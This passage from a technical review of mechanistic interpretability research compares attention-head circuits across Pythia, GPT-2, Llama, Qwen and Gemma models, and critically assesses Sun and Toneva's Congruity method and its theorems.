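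| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott treats a functional match as the minimum and the other kinds of match as additional support. A functional match requires corresponding parts of the two models to do the same thing, so equal outputs aren't enough. Functional and relational matches are the most relevant to whether two circuits run the same algorithm, because an algorithm specifies steps and how they feed into one another, but not when in training they appear.

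Induction heads match in four of the five ways. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, work with previous-token heads, and tend to be at similar relative depths. Trott reports knowing of no study that has compared their geometry (*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*).

To test the scheme, Trott looked for previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size. For each head, Trott measured the average share of a word's attention that goes to the word before it. Heads that attend strongly to the previous word emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. Their location was less consistent, and in Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

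The growth of this attention over training correlated on average at 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations add little to the finding about timing, since any two curves that rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also points out that attention patterns don't show what the rest of the model uses these heads for.

### Heads that change jobs during training

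Checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training, are easier to compare than separately trained models because head (4,6) at one checkpoint develops directly from head (4,6) at the one before. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used this correspondence to follow circuits through 300 billion tokens of training. They searched for circuits at 154 checkpoints in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, verb agreement and choosing a pronoun that fits a name.

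Even with this fixed correspondence, heads in Pythia-160M changed function. Head (4,6) became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head (5,9) was the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function late in training, as head (11,0) acquired it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

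Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the IOI algorithm had changed along with the heads. At the end of training, the main steps were the same as in GPT-2 small. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared, act alongside the name movers at the last step. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads in these roles again and calculated a share for each step:

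share = effect of disabling the heads in the expected role / effect of disabling every head that could act at that step

Suppose disabling all the heads that feed the name movers lowers the margin for the right name by 2, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.5. The S-inhibition heads' share of the effect is then 75%. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, such shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The shares stayed stable after the circuit formed, even when individual heads changed roles.

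This is fairly good evidence that the roles and the connections between them persisted even as different heads took over the roles. But the test checks only for the algorithm found at the end of training. With a share of 60%, other heads could be doing something else, and that could change during training without affecting the share much. The shares also don't show which signals pass between the heads. Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm only for IOI, and they expect that the results could differ for harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

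The IOI circuits were similar across model sizes but not identical. The circuits in the larger models have duplicate-token heads, but the one in Pythia-160M does not. Copy-suppression heads lower a word's score in both Pythia and GPT-2 small, but they affect the task differently. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right name, which hurts performance, while in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the repeated name, which helps.

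Larger models also tended to have circuits with more nodes, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Matching nodes one-to-one between a small and a large model would therefore usually leave some of the larger circuit's nodes unmatched.

### Patching from one model into another

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, also preserves the numbering of heads. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it, using prompts that state which object is in each of seven boxes and then ask what one box contains.

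One study found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. It then kept the same 72 heads in every model it tested and replaced the outputs of all other heads with average values.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
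| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trainable | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads had an accuracy of 0.01 or less. In Goat and FLoat, the 72 heads alone did better than all of Llama-7B, so arithmetic training improved how the model uses the existing circuit. The training also added to the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original 72. The difference in size alone limits their Jaccard similarity with the Llama circuit to at most 0.41.

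The researchers patched activations between prompts within each model to test whether the shared heads did the same job. As in Tang and colleagues' experiment with boxes, the model's answer shows whether the patched heads carry an object's position or the object itself.

Two groups of heads carried the position, and a third used it to fetch the object. Each of these groups had the same function in all four models. The researchers could not determine the function of a fourth group, whose heads mostly attend to the text about their own box.

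They next patched between models by giving Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt, then replacing the outputs of a group of heads in Llama-7B with those of the corresponding heads in the fine-tuned model. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of Goat or FLoat. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass the position to them also raised its accuracy substantially.

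The result for position is more informative than the result for the heads that fetch the object. Those heads write the answer, so patching them may just give Llama-7B the other model's better answer. When the position was patched instead, Llama-7B's own heads still had to use it to find the object, which they could do only if both models encode positions in much the same way.

This method works because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and, in these cases, left the directions in the residual stream largely intact. Two models trained separately could encode the same position in unrelated directions. Patching would then fail even if both ran the same algorithm, unless the researchers first learned a map from one model's activations to the other's. That map would have to be simple, for the same reason that an alignment map must be.

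### Comparing numbers in three model families

Models from different families differ in their training data, architecture and starting weights. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared six models on questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% of them correctly. They patched activations between prompts with the same two numbers in opposite orders.

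In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 stood out. Patching the first moved the output 37% of the way towards the other prompt's answer, and patching the second moved it 20% of the way. Both heads read from a head in layer 20. Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the model's activations along the two directions in which they vary most. The activations for "yes" and "no" prompts were mixed before layer 24 but formed separate groups after it, which suggests that the two heads write the result of the comparison. Adding or subtracting the main direction of either head's output shifted the model's answer and often reversed it.

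| Model | Effect of strongest head | Effect of second-strongest head | First layer whose input separates "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 25 of 36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 18 of 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 23 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 19 of 28 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 13 of 32 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 18 of 42 (partly) |

In all four Qwen models, the two groups separate at a similar relative depth, 64% to 69% of the way through the layers and just after the strongest head. In Llama and Gemma, they begin to separate at 41% to 43%, well before the strongest head. The strongest head in these two models therefore probably passes on a result that other components have already computed.

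Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models concentrate the computation in a few heads, while Llama and Gemma spread it over many components. Their figures support this for Gemma, where no head has a large effect, but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of its second-strongest, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models.

The case that Llama works differently therefore rests on the plots, which show only two directions. They wouldn't show a result stored along a third direction, so the Qwen models may also have the result earlier than the plots suggest. The researchers traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models, because they saw no clear set of heads to start from in the other two. Even within the Qwen family, the strongest connection they found had an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The families seem to differ in when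 the result appears, but it isn't clear that they compare numbers by different steps.

### Equivalence without an explicit algorithm

All of these comparisons require researchers to work out what the parts of each model do. Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without having to describe it. They define an interpretation as a causal abstraction of a circuit, and an implementation as any circuit that the interpretation abstracts. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same set of implementations.

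Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. Their algorithm, Congruity, works as follows.

1. For each model, find components that don't matter for the task.
2. Make variants of the model by changing only those components. The variants should keep the original's interpretation.
3. Draw two variants of model 1 and two of model 2, and record their hidden activations on the same inputs.
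4. Measure the distance between two variants by fitting one linear map that predicts the first variant's activations from the second's, and another that does the reverse. The distance is the larger of the two errors.
5. Check whether a variant of model 1 is closer to the other variant of model 1 than to a variant of model 2. Make the same check for model 2.
6. Repeat with new draws. Let p₁ be the share of draws in which the two variants of model 1 are closer to each other, and p₂ the same share for model 2.

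congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two models have the same set of implementations, a variant is equally likely to be closer to either model, so both shares are 0.5 and congruity is 1. If variants are always closer to their own model, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0.

#### Tests on known and unknown algorithms

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on their six list-checking programs, four of which begin by sorting the list. They translated each program into a transformer and trained 100 networks to reproduce its intermediate steps. The networks had two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

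Networks that implemented the same program had high congruity despite their different architectures. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between them and the other two programs. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, a score of 0.43 means that variants were closer to their own side in about 79% of draws, and 0.01 means more than 99%. The score therefore reflects partial similarity as well as exact matches.

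Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on IOI. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the activations of heads outside its known circuit with those from the same prompt with the two names swapped. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with the circuit studies, which found that IOI circuits are similar within each family but differ between them. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain some exceptions, such as a higher score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium.

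However, the families also differ in their training text and in how they split it into tokens, and either difference could make their activations less similar. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve by the same steps. If they still scored around 0.13, the method would be detecting differences between the families other than their algorithms.

The two experiments also used different ways of making variants. In the calibration, two variants of the same program could have different weights and even different numbers of layers. In the IOI experiment, all ten variants of a model had the same weights, so they covered only a small part of the possible implementations. The calibration therefore doesn't establish how accurate the method is on language models.

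Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks in GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token of ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. Although the two tasks are so different, 0.48 is higher than the average among the four sorting programs. Like overlap, a congruity score is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same setting.

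#### A perfect score for different models

The formula can also give a congruity of 1 when the two sets of variants are clearly different. Suppose all variants of model 1 are nearly identical, and each variant of model 2 is 10 units away from them, in directions perpendicular to each other. Any two variants of model 2 are then about 14 units apart, so each is closer to the variants of model 1 than to the other. This makes p₁ equal to 1 and p₂ equal to 0. Their sum is 1, the same as for identical sets, so the congruity is also 1. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal the problem.

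#### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva support the method with three theorems about the distance between two interpretations. To find this distance, take each implementation of one interpretation, measure how far it is from the nearest implementation of the other, and keep the largest value in either direction. The theorems rely on these assumptions:

- The two models give nearly the same outputs on the task.
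- A small change to a circuit causes only a proportionally small change in its representations, the layer-by-layer summary of its activations.
- The distance between implementations depends only on properties that can be recovered, approximately, from the representations.
- At every layer, a linear map can predict the output from the representation and another can predict the representation from the output, each within a stated error.

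One theorem gives an upper limit on the distance between two interpretations. The interpretations must be close if the models' representations are similar, the errors in the assumptions are small, and the implementations of each interpretation are similar to one another. The theorem also requires the second interpretation to have a suitable implementation in the first model's architecture. When an interpretation has very diverse implementations, the limit is too loose to be useful.

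Another theorem is meant to show that very different representations imply different interpretations, by setting a lower limit on the distance between the interpretations. The limit is calculated by subtracting the prediction errors and the difference in outputs from the distance between the representations. But a lemma in the same work proves that the distance between the representations can't exceed the amount subtracted. The lower limit is therefore never above zero, so it adds nothing to the fact that distances can't be negative.

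The theorems assume that every layer is nearly a linear function of the output, so two models with nearly equal outputs must have similar representations throughout. This assumption excludes the intermediate steps that usually distinguish algorithms. In three-number addition, for example, a layer that holds a + b can't be predicted from the total, because many values of a + b are compatible with the same total. Allowing a large prediction error includes such layers but weakens the theorems.

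The remaining theorem connects these distances to Congruity. It implies that when the interpretations differ, variants will usually be closer to their own model, unless variants of one interpretation have unusually different representations or variants of the two interpretations happen to have similar ones. The theorem includes a margin that can be any positive number, and a large enough margin makes both exceptions impossible. The theorem would then imply that variants are always closer to their own model, even if the two interpretations were identical and the true rate was one half. The argument does work if the distance between the interpretations exceeds the spread within them and the margin is less than half the difference between the two. The evidence for Congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

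#### Choosing what to vary and how to compare it

Congruity still requires some knowledge of each model's circuit, because the researcher has to know which components they can safely change. Sun and Toneva reply that it's enough to identify individual components that don't matter, which is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. But components that seem unimportant when tested one at a time can matter together, so testing single heads could wrongly mark GPT-2 small's backup name movers as safe to change.

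Because the maps are linear, two models will look different if one stores a value along a straight line and the other stores it in a form that no linear map can recover, even if both use the value in the same way. Sun and Toneva note that researchers could transform the activations before comparing them, but more flexible comparisons make it easier for different algorithms to look alike. Congruity also never puts one model's activations into the other, so it doesn't test whether later layers use the information the two models share.

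The choice of which components to vary also determines the level at which Congruity compares two models. Sun and Toneva hope that researchers will be able to interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one, and they describe Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B as equivalent on IOI. But Tigges and colleagues found that the larger model's circuit uses duplicate-token heads and the smaller model's doesn't. A description of the smaller circuit would cover the main steps of the larger circuit but leave out one of the ways the larger model detects the repeated name.
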